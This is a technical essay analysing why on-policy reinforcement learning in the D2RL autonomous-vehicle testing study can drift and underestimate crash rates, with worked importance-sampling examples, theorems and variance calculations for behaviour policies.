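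Training updates the policy after each batch, so the typical batch determines how the policy changes. That batch contains only type 1 crashes, so training can reduce the estimated $J$ only by making them more likely. Raising their probability from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the estimate. If the two types are alternatives at the same critical moment, some of the added probability comes from type 2, and the next batch is even less likely to contain a type 2 crash. Because each policy collects the data used to train the next, training can keep missing type 2 crashes.

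The occasional batch with a type 2 crash pushes hard in the other direction, but it has little effect because PPO limits how far one batch can move the policy and clipping reduces the penalty. Even if that batch doubled the probability of a type 2 crash to two in a million, the next one would be about 50 batches away, and every batch in between would favour type 1.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* calls a closely related difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem. Its method fits the sampling distribution $q$ by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of failures to $q$. This divergence becomes very large if $q$ neglects some failures, so minimizing it should make $q$ cover all of them. But computing it requires samples from the distribution of failures, which is what $q$ is supposed to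 approximate. A common workaround is to reweight samples from the current $q$, but according to the paper, the resulting estimate is especially noisy if $q$ is still far from its target. $J$ likewise penalizes neglected crashes heavily, but an agent that learns from its own samples rarely encounters the penalty.

Missing data can keep a policy from producing a type of crash, but something else must first make that crash rare. Suppose training starts from a policy that produces each of the two types of crash in 1% of episodes. An on-policy batch of 10,000 episodes then contains about 100 of each, and the exact gradient raises the probability of both. The loop begins only if the untrained policy already produces one type too rarely for it to appear in the batch, or if another part of the training process lowers its probability. A crash that depends on a long series of choices could be rare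 from the start. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ at every critical moment, any particular series of ten choices occurs about once in 1,000 tries.

### Hiding the crashes with the largest weights

The more important problem, according to Feng and colleagues, is that on-policy training can mislead the policy into "purposely hiding the crashes that are difficult to evaluate". For the variance, the difficult crashes are those with large weights. The exact objective does not reward the agent for avoiding them, because the penalty per crash grows faster than the number of crashes falls. Halving $q$ halves the number of crashes but quadruples the squared weight of each, so the total penalty doubles.

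This protection disappears if the penalty has an upper limit, and D2RL clips its reward at $-100$. Let $k$ be the scale by which training multiplies the penalty and $c$ the limit, and leave out any added constant for now. A crash then costs $\min(c,\ k\,W_\pi W_b)$. On-policy, both weights equal $P/q$ and the crash occurs with probability $q$, so its expected cost is

$$q\cdot\min\left(c,\ \frac{kP^2}{q^2}\right)=\min\left(cq,\ \frac{kP^2}{q}\right).$$

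For large $q$, the second expression is smaller, and the agent lowers its cost by causing the crash more often. For small $q$, the first expression applies, and the cost goes to zero as $q$ does. The two expressions are equal when the weight is $\sqrt{c/k}$. When a crash has a larger weight than this, the agent lowers its cost by avoiding it.

With a separate behaviour policy, the crash occurs in the data with probability $q_b$ whatever the target policy does. Its expected cost is

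$$q_b\cdot\min\left(c,\ \frac{kP^2}{q_\pi q_b}\right)=\min\left(c\,q_b,\ \frac{kP^2}{q_\pi}\right).$$

This expression never falls when $q_\pi$ falls, so the agent can't gain by avoiding the crash. Beyond the limit, however, it stays at $c\,q_b$ and its gradient is zero, so the reward gives the agent no reason to make the crash either rarer or more common.

The following table shows both formulas applied to type 2 crashes, with $c = 100$ and $k = 100$. The limit takes effect at a weight product of 1.

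| Target policy's probability of a type 2 crash | Cost without clipping | Clipped cost, on-policy | Clipped cost, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.0000016 | 0.0000016 | 0.0000016 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
| $4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.0016 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.16 | 0.000001 | 0.16 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 1.6 | 0.0000001 | 1 |

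The on-policy cost is highest when the target policy produces the crash as often as ordinary traffic does. Below that rate, making the crash rarer lowers the cost, so it looks like an improvement. At a rate of $10^{-9}$, the on-policy cost is 16 million times too low, while the off-policy cost is too low by less than half.

At this scale, only crashes that the target policy makes rarer than ordinary traffic does are at risk, but the scale is too small to be practical. A type 1 crash from the drifted policy would receive a penalty of $4 \times 10^{-8}$, which a neural network could hardly learn from. A more practical scale would bring the penalty for a typical crash close to 1. Because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, an agent with a limit of 100 would then gain by avoiding any crash with more than ten times the typical weight.

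If the typical weight is 0.0006, as it is for type 1 crashes under the fixed behaviour policy, this rule sets $k$ at about 2.8 million and the threshold at 0.006. The target policy would start to avoid type 2 crashes once it produced them in fewer than one episode in 1,500, which is still 167 times as often as in ordinary traffic. If the scale adjusts to recent rewards, the threshold falls as an on-policy agent gets better at causing type 1 crashes, because their weights shrink and $k$ rises. Type 2 crashes whose weights used to be below the threshold can then end up above it. The article doesn't give the scaling rule, so it is unknown how strong this effect was in the D2RL experiments.

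The larger scale also shows the limits of a fixed behaviour policy. At $k \approx 2.8$ million, the off-policy loss from type 2 crashes stops rising once the target policy's probability falls below about 1 in 22,000. The drifted policy's probability is one in a million, so it would get no signal to recover. Each batch contains 100 type 2 crashes, but their clipped reward stays equally bad after any small change to the policy. Since the loss is flat, the network could also drift further while it improves its handling of other crashes.

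An agent that avoids crashes with large weights does not necessarily crash less overall. A large weight means that a crash is rarer in the agent's own data than in ordinary traffic, so these crashes hardly affect the total. If the agent replaces them with crashes that have small weights, the training crash rate can rise even though the agent has stopped testing part of the car's behaviour.

### A bonus for every crash

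A constant in the reward could push the policy in the same direction. Suppose rescaling adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of every crash episode but nothing to the others, so a crash earns $b - k\,W_\pi W_b$. Off-policy, such a constant doesn't affect which target policy is best. On-policy, the average reward becomes

$$b\,Q_\pi-kJ,$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the target policy's own crash rate in the adversarial tests. The agent now earns more by crashing more often, and the bonus is the same for every kind of crash. It therefore has a reason to choose whichever crash is easiest to cause.

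A small extension of the two-crash example shows how much this can matter. In each episode, the target policy now has to choose between a cut-in, which leads to a type 1 crash half the time, and hard braking, which leads to a type 2 crash one time in ten. The natural probabilities of the crashes stay the same. If the policy cuts in with probability $a$, then

$$J(a)=\frac{7.2\times10^{-11}}{a}+\frac{1.6\times10^{-10}}{1-a}.$$

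The best choice is $a = 0.40$, so the policy should brake more often than it cuts in, even though braking causes fewer crashes. We then add a bonus of 100, the upper end of D2RL's reward range, and keep $k \approx 2.8$ million. The table shows the policy with the highest average reward in three cases. In the third, clipping also keeps total rewards from falling below $-100$, and each manoeuvre has a probability of at least 0.001.

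| On-policy reward | Best cut-in probability | Episodes with a crash | Type 2 crashes per 10,000 episodes | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.40 | 26% | 600 | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| Bonus | 0.997 | 50% | 3 | $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Bonus and clipping | 0.999 | 50% | 1 | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The bonus nearly doubles the number of crashes and makes $J$ about 100 times larger. An engineer who watched only the crash rate would think training was going well. Without clipping, the growing penalty for type 2 crashes eventually stops the shift. With clipping, the penalty reaches its limit before it balances the bonus, so the agent's probability of braking falls to its lower limit. The next batch then contains about one type 2 crash, so the problem of missing data begins as well.

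An on-policy agent with a large bonus therefore behaves much like the crash-seeking agent in the corner-case experiment.

It is unclear whether D2RL's rescaling adds such a bonus. The reward's upper limit of $+100$ suggests that it might, but engineers often clip to a symmetric range out of habit. In the published article's main results figure, an axis that probably shows the training reward runs from just below zero to positive values. This is also weak evidence for a bonus, because the original reward could never be positive.

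Even if the training reward were positive, that would not show which episodes receive the constant. If training adds the same constant to every episode, with or without a crash, the average reward rises equally for all policies and on-policy training is unaffected. The constant acts as a bonus only if it is added to crash episodes alone. The rescaling code would show which episodes receive it. Another way to find out is to rerun the on-policy experiment without the constant and see whether the policy still drifts.

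### A gradient with the wrong sign

The last possible cause lies in the training algorithm. Papini and colleagues give the standard policy gradient, which the classic algorithm REINFORCE estimates by multiplying each episode's reward by the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\pi(x)\right].$$

This formula assumes that the reward $R(x)$ depends only on what happens in the episode, so changing the policy can change how often an episode occurs but not its reward. The reward $-I\,W_\pi^2$ violates this assumption if the agent's actions are the manoeuvres themselves, because the weight $W_\pi$ then contains the policy's probability of making them.

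When the policy changes, the average reward therefore changes in two ways, and the full gradient has two terms:

$$-\nabla_\theta J=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[-I\,W_\pi^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\pi\right]}_{\text{crashes become more frequent}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[2\,I\,W_\pi^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\pi\right]}_{\text{each crash costs less}}=\mathbb{E}_{q_\pi}\left[I\,W_\pi^2\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\pi\right].$$

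If the policy produces a crash 1% more often, the crash's weight falls by about 1% and its squared weight by about 2%. There are then 1% more penalties, each about 2% smaller, so the total penalty falls by about 1%. An algorithm that treats the weight as a fixed number counts the extra penalties but not the reduction in their size. Its gradient therefore has the right magnitude but the wrong sign, and training increases the variance instead of reducing it. PPO subtracts a predicted reward before each update, but this doesn't correct the sign, because subtracting a prediction that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged.

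In the previous section's example with a single critical step, $J$ was smallest at $\varepsilon \approx 0.41$. Starting from $\varepsilon = 0.5$, training with the correct gradient would lower $\varepsilon$ towards this minimum. The reversed gradient would instead raise $\varepsilon$ to its upper limit of 0.999, where $J$ is about 340 times its minimum. Starting from 0.3, the reversed gradient would lower $\varepsilon$ to its lower limit of 0.001, where $J$ is about 170 times its minimum. Training could therefore make the cut-in almost certain or very rare, depending on where it started.

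D2RL avoids this error if the network's action is $\varepsilon$ rather than the manoeuvre, the reading proposed in the previous section. When the agent collects its own data, the simulation draws a manoeuvre with the chosen probability $\varepsilon$ and records both. The weight depends on these recorded values, so later changes to the network affect how often it chooses a given $\varepsilon$, but not the reward for an episode once $\varepsilon$ has been chosen. The standard formula then applies, and the average reward for choosing $\varepsilon$ is $-J(\varepsilon)$. In the example, choosing 0.5 gives an average reward of $-3.00 \times 10^{-8}$ and choosing 0.4 gives $-2.92 \times 10^{-8}$, so PPO would correctly move towards 0.4.

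This argument concerns the choice of action, so it applies whichever policy collects the data. PPO has the same difficulty with the sign of the off-policy reward, as the previous section explained. A reversed gradient would therefore have spoiled D2RL's off-policy training too, yet the variance fell in that experiment. Feng and colleagues describe the on-policy comparison as using the target policy in place of the behaviour policy. If the rest of the code was the same, a reversed gradient is unlikely to have caused the drift they observed.

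## How a drifted agent reports too low a crash rate

The agent's crash-rate estimate stays unbiased whatever causes the drift, because D2RL's limits on $\varepsilon$ keep every natural crash possible. Feng and colleagues nevertheless found that their on-policy agent underestimated the crash rate. This can happen because an unbiased estimate is correct on average over infinitely many test series, but a tester runs only one. The average can be exact even if 99 series out of 100 give too low a rate and the other gives one that is far too high.

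### One series of 10,000 tests

In the two-crash example, the true crash rate is $10^{-5}$. The drifted policy causes a type 1 crash in 30% of tests, each with a weight of 0.00002, and a type 2 crash in one test in a million, with a weight of 4. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tests with this policy. The chance that they include no type 2 crash is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or 99%. About 3,000 type 1 crashes occur, and the estimate is

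$$\hat\mu=\frac{3{,}000\times0.00002}{10{,}000}=6\times10^{-6}.$$

That is the rate of type 1 crashes alone, 40% below the truth.

The tester has no reason to doubt it. Every test has contributed either 0 or 0.00002 to the sum, and the relative half-width calculated from these results is

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.7}{0.3\times10{,}000}}\approx0.025.$$

The 90% confidence interval therefore runs from about $5.85\times10^{-6}$ to $6.15\times10^{-6}$. The true rate is more than 25 half-widths above the estimate. The formula for the interval is correct, but it uses the spread of the results, which the tester can calculate only from crashes that occurred.

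One series in a hundred does include a type 2 crash. That single crash adds $4/10{,}000$ to the estimate and brings it to about $4.06\times10^{-4}$, or 40 times the true rate. The average over all series is

$$0.99\times(6\times10^{-6})+0.01\times(4.06\times10^{-4})=10^{-5},$$

as the theory requires. But no series of this length gives an answer near $10^{-5}$. In the series with the type 2 crash, the relative half-width jumps to about 160%, so the tester would probably distrust the result and might suspect a software error. The measured precision is excellent in the series that missed 40% of the crash rate and terrible in the one that found it.

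Underestimates are typical of importance sampling with a poor $q$. Weights are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate has at most a $1/c$ chance of being $c$ or more times the true rate. For example, whatever the policy, the estimate can be ten or more times too high in at most one series in ten. No similar bound applies to low estimates. A policy can give an estimate that is too low in 99.99% of series, provided that the estimates in the remaining series are high enough to bring the average up to the true rate.

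More tests help, but slowly.

| Number of tests | Chance of no type 2 crash | Relative half-width without one | Estimate with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 99.99% | 30% | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 2.5% | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.8% | 0.00005 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 0.25% | 0.00001 |

Without a type 2 crash, the estimate is about 0.000006 in every row. Between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, the half-width falls by a factor of three, but nine out of ten series still produce the same wrong estimate. A series needs more than about 700,000 tests before it is more likely than not to contain a type 2 crash.

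Repeating the series is not much of a safeguard either, because the results would probably agree and seem to confirm a rate that is too low. If ten teams each ran 10,000 tests with this policy, there would be a 90% chance that all ten reported about $6\times10^{-6}$.

### The stopping rule favours the drifted policy

Testers don't usually fix the number of tests in advance. D2RL stops testing once the relative half-width falls to 0.3. The drifted policy reaches that threshold after about 70 tests, with roughly 20 type 1 crashes. The chance that those tests include a type 2 crash is 0.007%.

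Given its true variance, this policy needs 4.8 million tests to reach the same precision, compared with 3 million for plain simulation. A tester who judged the policy by how many tests it ran before stopping would calculate a speed-up of about 43,000. The fixed behaviour policy, which produces both types of crash in 1% of tests, would need about 1,500 tests and give the right answer, but by the same measure its speed-up is only 2,000. The number of tests needed to reach a half-width of 0.3 therefore measures efficiency only if the policy covers all the important crashes. If the policy neglects some of them, the number falls, because crashes of one kind have similar weights and the measured spread is low.

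With plain simulation, a tester can easily see when there were too few tests. At a crash rate of $10^{-5}$, a series of 10,000 ordinary tests has about a 90% chance of producing no crashes, which shows the tester that the series was too short. With the drifted policy, the same number of tests produces 3,000 crashes and a narrow confidence interval, even though the estimated crash rate is too low.

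### Where heavy weights come from in D2RL

The type 2 crash in this example has an assumed weight of 4. In D2RL, a single decision can produce a much larger weight, since an ordinary manoeuvre at $\varepsilon = 0.999$ multiplies the weight by nearly 1,000. The dangerous manoeuvre seldom raises the weight much. Even at the lower limit of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it raises the weight only if human drivers make that manoeuvre more than once in 1,000 such moments. Weights far above 1 therefore come mostly from crashes that follow an ordinary manoeuvre at a moment when the agent almost always attacks.

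In this example, human drivers cut in with probability 0.0001 at one critical moment, and half of these cut-ins end in a crash. This time, ordinary manoeuvres can also lead to a later crash, with probability 0.00005, for example because a second vehicle swerves into the car's lane. Each route to a crash contributes 0.00005, so the crash rate for episodes that reach this moment is 0.0001. A policy that has drifted to $\varepsilon = 0.999$ samples the two routes as follows.

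| The crash follows | Natural probability | Probability under the policy | Weight | Expected number in 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-in | 0.00005 | 0.4995 | 0.0001 | 4,995 |
| An ordinary manoeuvre | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

Out of 2,000 series of 10,000 tests each, about 1,999 give half the true crash rate, with a relative half-width below 2%. The remaining series gives about 0.1, which is 1,000 times too high. In this state, the variance is lowest when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.01, because half of the crash rate comes from manoeuvres that the agent would otherwise suppress.

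Several critical moments in one episode can produce heavy weights at more moderate values of $\varepsilon$. In the two-lane, 400-metre setting, Feng and colleagues discarded 95.7% of the training episodes and 99.78% of the steps. The remaining 4.3% of episodes contained all the critical steps, and about one in twenty of the steps in these episodes was critical. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 400 metres in about 13 seconds, or 133 steps, so these episodes had around seven critical steps each. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.9 at all seven and the selected vehicle drives normally every time, the episode has a weight of about ten million. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the weight is 128. Vehicles in natural traffic drive normally through most critical moments. If a crash can still follow when they do, the agent's tests will hardly ever include it.

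### The missed-region theorem

Statisticians have proved that this failure can occur even with a very simple sampler. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, consider a standard normal variable $X$, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a rare event with two separate regions:

$$X\ge\gamma\quad\text{or}\quad X\le-k\gamma,\qquad 0<k<3.$$

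The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on $\gamma$, so it samples the upper region often and the lower one rarely. The estimate is still unbiased, because a normal distribution gives every interval a positive probability. Each draw that lands in either region counts with the weight $W(x)=e^{-\gamma x+\gamma^2/2}$, the ratio of the original density to the sampling density.

Theorem 2 of the paper, the missed-region theorem, describes what happens as $\gamma$ grows and the event becomes rarer. The true variance, divided by the squared probability of the event, grows exponentially. Even so, if the number of draws $n$ grows only polynomially in $\gamma$, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone. Writing $\bar\Phi(\gamma)$ for the probability that $X\ge\gamma$, the chance of a relative deviation larger than $\delta$ from this wrong value is

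$$\Pr\left(\left|\hat\mu-\bar\Phi(\gamma)\right|>\delta\,\bar\Phi(\gamma)\right)=O\left(\frac{\gamma}{n\,\delta^2}\right),$$

which falls as the number of draws rises. The theorem also covers the error that the tester measures. With high probability, the average squared output divided by the squared average output stays near or below

$$\frac{e^{\gamma^2}\,\bar\Phi(2\gamma)}{\bar\Phi(\gamma)^2},$$

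and this quantity grows only in proportion to $\gamma$. The measured error remains modest while the true error explodes.

Take $\gamma=4$ and $k=1$, so the event is exceeding 4 in either direction. Its probability is $6.33\times10^{-5}$, split equally between the two sides. Half of the draws from the bell curve around $+4$ land above 4, where their weights are 0.0003 or less. A draw below $-4$ has a probability of $6\times10^{-16}$ and a weight of at least 26 billion. In practice, no such draw occurs, so the estimate settles at $3.17\times10^{-5}$, half the true value. The formula gives a measured ratio of 5.5, which means a relative half-width of 3.5% after 10,000 draws. A tester who stops at a relative half-width of 30% would finish after about 140 draws.

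Moving the lower threshold shows that the size of the error depends on how much probability the missed region holds.

| Event | True probability | Typical estimate | Estimate as a share of the truth | True variance divided by squared probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 or below −3 | 0.00138 | 0.0000317 | 2.3% | $4\times10^{12}$ |
| Above 4 or below −4 | 0.0000633 | 0.0000317 | 50% | $1\times10^{15}$ |
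| Above 4 or below −5 | 0.0000320 | 0.0000317 | 99% | $1\times10^{15}$ |

The measured counterpart of the last column is about 4.5 in every row. In the bottom row the true variance is as bad as in the middle row, yet the typical estimate is almost right, because the missed region holds less than 1% of the probability. A huge second moment means that some crashes have weights large enough to dominate the variance. Those crashes can be a large or a tiny part of the crash rate, so the estimate isn't necessarily far too low. The theorem's range for $k$ has a similar explanation. When $k$ exceeds 3, the lower region is so improbable that ignoring it no longer makes the relative variance explode.

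*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier version of the theorem, which gives weaker support for the claim about the measured error. It bounds the ratio of the measured variance to the squared estimate by a term of order $n^2$, with probability above $1-1/2^n$. But if the outputs are never negative and at least one is positive, that ratio can't exceed $n$, so the bound holds almost automatically and doesn't show that the error looks small. The longer paper's bound does show this, because it doesn't grow with the number of draws.

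Neither version concerns trained agents directly. The theorem shows that a fixed sampler can miss a region without any sign in its output, but not how often training produces such a sampler. Arief and colleagues argue that learned samplers run the same risk. They name the cross-entropy method, which fits each new sampling distribution to draws from the previous one, much as on-policy training improves an agent on its own data. If the family of distributions is too simple or the fitting stops too early, the final distribution can leave out a region, as the bell curve around $+4$ does. They also note that hitting the rare event more often does not by itself give a better estimate than plain simulation. In the example with $\gamma=4$, the sampler raises the event's frequency from 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 2 but still misses half of its probability.

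### The on-policy agent in the Nature study

Feng and colleagues compared the two schemes in their basic experiment, which used 400-metre episodes on a two-lane highway. They tested AV-I, one of their two simulated car models.

During training, the on-policy crash rate rose substantially while the off-policy crash rate stayed flat. In later tests, the on-policy agent underestimated the crash rate, whereas the off-policy agent's estimate agreed with naturalistic simulation. The article plots the training crash rates in thousandths and the estimates in units of $10^{-7}$, but its text doesn't give a number for the on-policy estimate.

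The figures for the other two cases are more complete. The crash counts, average weight and final half-widths in the table are calculated from the published figures with simple arithmetic. The average weight assumes that the off-policy estimate equals the naturalistic rate.

| | Naturalistic simulation | Off-policy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Share of episodes with a crash | $1.58\times10^{-7}$ | $3.21\times10^{-3}$ |
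| Number of crashes | about 37 | about 10,100 |
| Average weight of a crash | 1 | about 0.00005 |
| Tests to reach a relative half-width of 0.3 | 190 million | 91,000 on average |
| Relative half-width after all episodes | 27% | about 5% |

The off-policy agent causes crashes 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but it reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100. If all its crashes had the same weight, roughly 9,300 tests would have been enough. It needs about ten times as many because the weights vary, and a few crashes with large weights account for most of the variance.

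That spread also makes the stopping point erratic. In the series the article plots, the half-width reached 0.3 after 49,600 tests. The average of 91,000 tests comes from bootstrap sampling, which builds many artificial series by drawing at random from recorded tests. A series can stop early because it doesn't yet include one of the heavier crashes, and its half-width is then too small. The bootstrap captures this variation among recorded crashes, but it can't account for kinds of crashes missing from the recorded tests.

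A crash with a large weight would have been easy to see in the off-policy series. A single crash with a weight of 1 would have added $1/3{,}150{,}000$, or $3.2\times10^{-7}$, to the estimate, which is twice the entire crash rate. Since the estimate agreed with the naturalistic one, none of the 10,100 crashes can have had a weight near 1.

### Why the rising crash rate is weak evidence

The two curves in the plot of training crash rates measure different policies. The on-policy curve shows the crash rate of the agent being trained, which rises as the agent learns to cause crashes. The off-policy curve shows the crash rate of the fixed behaviour policy that generates the data, which stays the same whatever the target policy learns. The off-policy target policy also learned to cause crashes, though the plot makes it look unchanged. Its crash rate of 3.21 per 1,000 tests appears only in the test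 results.

Successful training should also raise the crash rate. In the two-crash example, the ideal policy has the highest crash rate, followed by the drifted policy and then the fixed behaviour policy, even though the drifted policy's second moment is about 3,000 times larger than the behaviour policy's. Feng and colleagues themselves call the increase misleading.

The low estimate is stronger evidence of drift, but it doesn't establish drift by itself either. Any agent with badly spread weights will usually underestimate the crash rate, including one that has learned nothing. An untrained network that sets $\varepsilon$ to about 0.5 everywhere gives a weight of 128 to a crash that follows seven ordinary manoeuvres, and its tests would rarely include such a crash. Its estimate would be low because it never learned to cover those crashes.

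The rising crash rate shows that the on-policy agent learned something, but the low estimate shows that it did not learn to cover all the important crashes. Unless the weights contain a programming error, it must have learned to produce some crashes while neglecting others that make up a noticeable part of the crash rate, as Feng and colleagues' explanation predicts. It remains unclear whether training made the neglected crashes less likely or merely failed to find them, which are separate parts of that explanation. Estimates from agents saved at several points in training could distinguish the two, because the typical estimate should fall as training proceeds if training is making those crashes less likely.

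Breaking down the on-policy agent's crashes by type would also help test this explanation. For the off-policy agent, the article compares the weighted rates of four types of crash (sideswipe, rear-end, angle and head-on) with those of natural traffic, along with the speed difference at impact and three measures of near misses. It has no such comparison for the on-policy agent. If the on-policy agent's estimates had matched the true rate of rear-end crashes but included almost no sideswipes, they would support the explanation far more strongly than a low total does.

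The article also does not state how many agents Feng and colleagues trained under each scheme. It mentions on-policy "experiments" in the plural, and the plotted estimates have 90% confidence bands. Such bands normally show how much results vary between tests of a trained agent, and leave out differences between training runs. Those differences could be large here, because on-policy training can amplify early bad luck. One run per scheme would be enough to show that on-policy training can fail in this way, but it would take several to show that it usually does.

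### The limits of the benchmark

The naturalistic crash rate that both agents have to match is itself estimated from about 37 crashes, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly $1.15\times10^{-7}$ to $2.0\times10^{-7}$. An on-policy estimate of, say, $1.4\times10^{-7}$ would be below the naturalistic rate but well within its error. The underestimation is convincing only if the shortfall was clearly larger than this error, and readers can judge that only from the article's plot.

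The same uncertainty affects the favorable result for the off-policy agent. If the true rate were $2.0\times10^{-7}$, an off-policy estimate equal to the benchmark would be a fifth too low. The comparison by crash type is even less precise, because the 37 natural crashes are split among four types, or about nine each if the types are equally common. A type responsible for 5% of all crashes would be expected to appear about twice, with a 16% chance of not appearing at all. Feng and colleagues claim agreement only "within the evaluation precision", and that precision is much lower for natural traffic than for the agent.

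The article compares off-policy with on-policy training only in the basic experiment. It reports that the agent trained against AV-I also gave an accurate estimate for the second car model, AV-II, without retraining and about 1,000 times faster than plain simulation. At a roundabout in Germany, the off-policy method needed 3,760 tests instead of 8.9 million. The article also gives results as numbers of tests for six further highway settings, with two or three lanes and distances of up to 25 kilometres. These numbers are little evidence of accuracy without a matching crash rate from natural traffic, because a policy that neglects some crashes can reach a half-width of 0.3 sooner than one that covers them all.

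This matters most for the experiments with a physical car, a Lincoln MKZ that drove on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. The estimates reached the 0.3 threshold after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. For that to happen, the agents must have caused a crash in at least 16% of tests on the first track and 20% on the second, even if all the crashes had the same weight. A series of 117 tests will probably miss any kind of crash that the agent produces less than once in 200 tests. Feng and colleagues estimated that plain testing would take 25 million and 21 million tests, far too many to drive on a track, so there was no measured natural crash rate that could have shown the estimates were too low.

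## What the separate behaviour policy costs in variance

A fixed behaviour policy keeps neglected crashes in the training data, but it also makes those data noisier than they could be. During testing, however, the target policy drives the background vehicles, so the variance of one test is $J-\mu^2$ whichever policy collected the training data. The behaviour policy affects the final crash-rate estimate only through how good a target policy the training produces.

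For each episode, training uses the product of the two weights,

$$Y(x)=I(x)\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x),$$

which is the reward without its minus sign. Its average over the behaviour policy's episodes is $J$. The relative second moment

$$M=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[Y(x)^2\right]}{J^2}$$

measures how widely single episodes scatter around that average. After $n$ episodes, the estimate of $J$ has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{(M-1)/n}$. If $M$ is 1, every episode gives $J$ exactly. If $M$ is 101, an error of 10% takes 10,000 episodes.

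### The best behaviour policy for a given target

Theorem 2 of the D2RL paper identifies the behaviour policy with the smallest $M$. Feng and colleagues leave the proof to their supplement, but a short standard argument gives the same result. Hold the target policy fixed and write $f(x)=I(x)P(x)^2/q_\pi(x)$. Then $J$ is the sum of $f(x)$ over all episodes, and the training signal is $Y(x)=f(x)/q_b(x)$. Its second moment is

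$$\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[Y^2\right]=\sum_x\frac{f(x)^2}{q_b(x)}\;\ge\;\left(\sum_x f(x)\right)^2=J^2.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that the probabilities $q_b(x)$ add up to 1. The two sides are equal if $q_b(x)$ is proportional to $f(x)$. Since the ideal test distribution is $q_{\pi^*}(x)=I(x)P(x)/\mu$, this condition becomes

$$q_{b}^*(x)\;\propto\;\frac{q_{\pi^*}(x)^2}{q_\pi(x)}\;\propto\;\frac{I(x)\,P(x)^2}{q_\pi(x)}.$$

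With this behaviour policy, $M$ is 1 and the training signal has no variance. In importance sampling generally, the best distribution for estimating an average samples each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its value, a result that *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) restates from Owen's textbook. The variance is then zero if the values all have the same sign, as they do here because $Y$ is never negative.

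The target policy's probability is in the denominator, so the best behaviour policy concentrates on crashes that the target policy produces too rarely. The drifted policy in the two-crash example produces mostly type 1 crashes and very few type 2 crashes. The best behaviour policy for it would produce a type 2 crash in nearly every episode and a type 1 crash in about one episode in 133,000.

Feng and colleagues describe the best behaviour policy as nearly inversely proportional to the target policy, and conclude that on-policy data are far from optimal, particularly at the beginning of training. This no longer holds if the target policy reaches the ideal distribution by the end of training, because $q_\pi$ then cancels one of the two factors of $q_{\pi^*}$ and the best behaviour policy is the target policy itself. Theorem 2 therefore supports using a separate behaviour policy early in training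 and after any drift, and using on-policy data once the target policy is good.

We can't use $q_b^*$ directly. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) derives a zero-variance behaviour policy for the related problem of estimating a policy's average reward, but that policy depends on the unknown average and on the unknown reward function. In traffic, we would need to know in advance which episodes end in a crash. The zero-variance result also assumes a deterministic environment. If the car under test reacts partly at random, the background vehicles can't control which reaction occurs, so there may be no policy for them that produces exactly $q_b^*$. Papini and colleagues make the same point about policy-gradient methods, where generally no policy an agent could follow produces the ideal distribution over episodes.

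### What the fixed policy costs at the optimum

Suppose training has reached the ideal target policy. Every crash then has the weight $W_\pi=\mu$, and the training signal simplifies to $\mu\,I(x)\,W_b(x)$. Apart from the constant $\mu$, this is the result of one crash-rate test with the behaviour policy in control. Its relative second moment is

$$M=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q_b}\left[\mu^2\,I\,W_b^2\right]}{\mu^4}=\frac{J(q_b)}{\mu^2},$$

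where $J(q_b)$ is the second moment of the tests if the behaviour policy runs them. Estimating the objective of a perfect agent is therefore as noisy as measuring the crash rate with the crude fixed policy.

For other target policies, the general formula is

$$M=\frac{1}{J^2}\sum_x\frac{I(x)\,P(x)^4}{q_\pi(x)^2\,q_b(x)}.$$

The table applies it to the two-crash example as the drifted policy recovers. In the last column, a type 2 crash requires two dangerous manoeuvres in a row. The behaviour policy makes each with probability 0.01, so it produces the crash in one episode in 10,000 instead of one in 100.

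| Target policy | $M$, on-policy data | $M$, fixed behaviour policy | $M$, fixed policy, type 2 needs two manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted: type 1 in 30% of episodes, type 2 in one in a million | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Type 1 in 30%, type 2 in 1% | 87 | 87 | 8,700 |
| Type 1 in 30%, type 2 in 10% | 3.9 | 51 | 3,300 |
| Ideal: type 1 in 60%, type 2 in 40% | 1 | 52 | 1,636 |

In the top row, type 2 crashes account for almost all of $J$, so $M$ is roughly one over their frequency in the data. The behaviour policy produces these crashes in 1% of episodes. On-policy data are as good as off-policy data when the target policy matches that rate, and better once it exceeds it.

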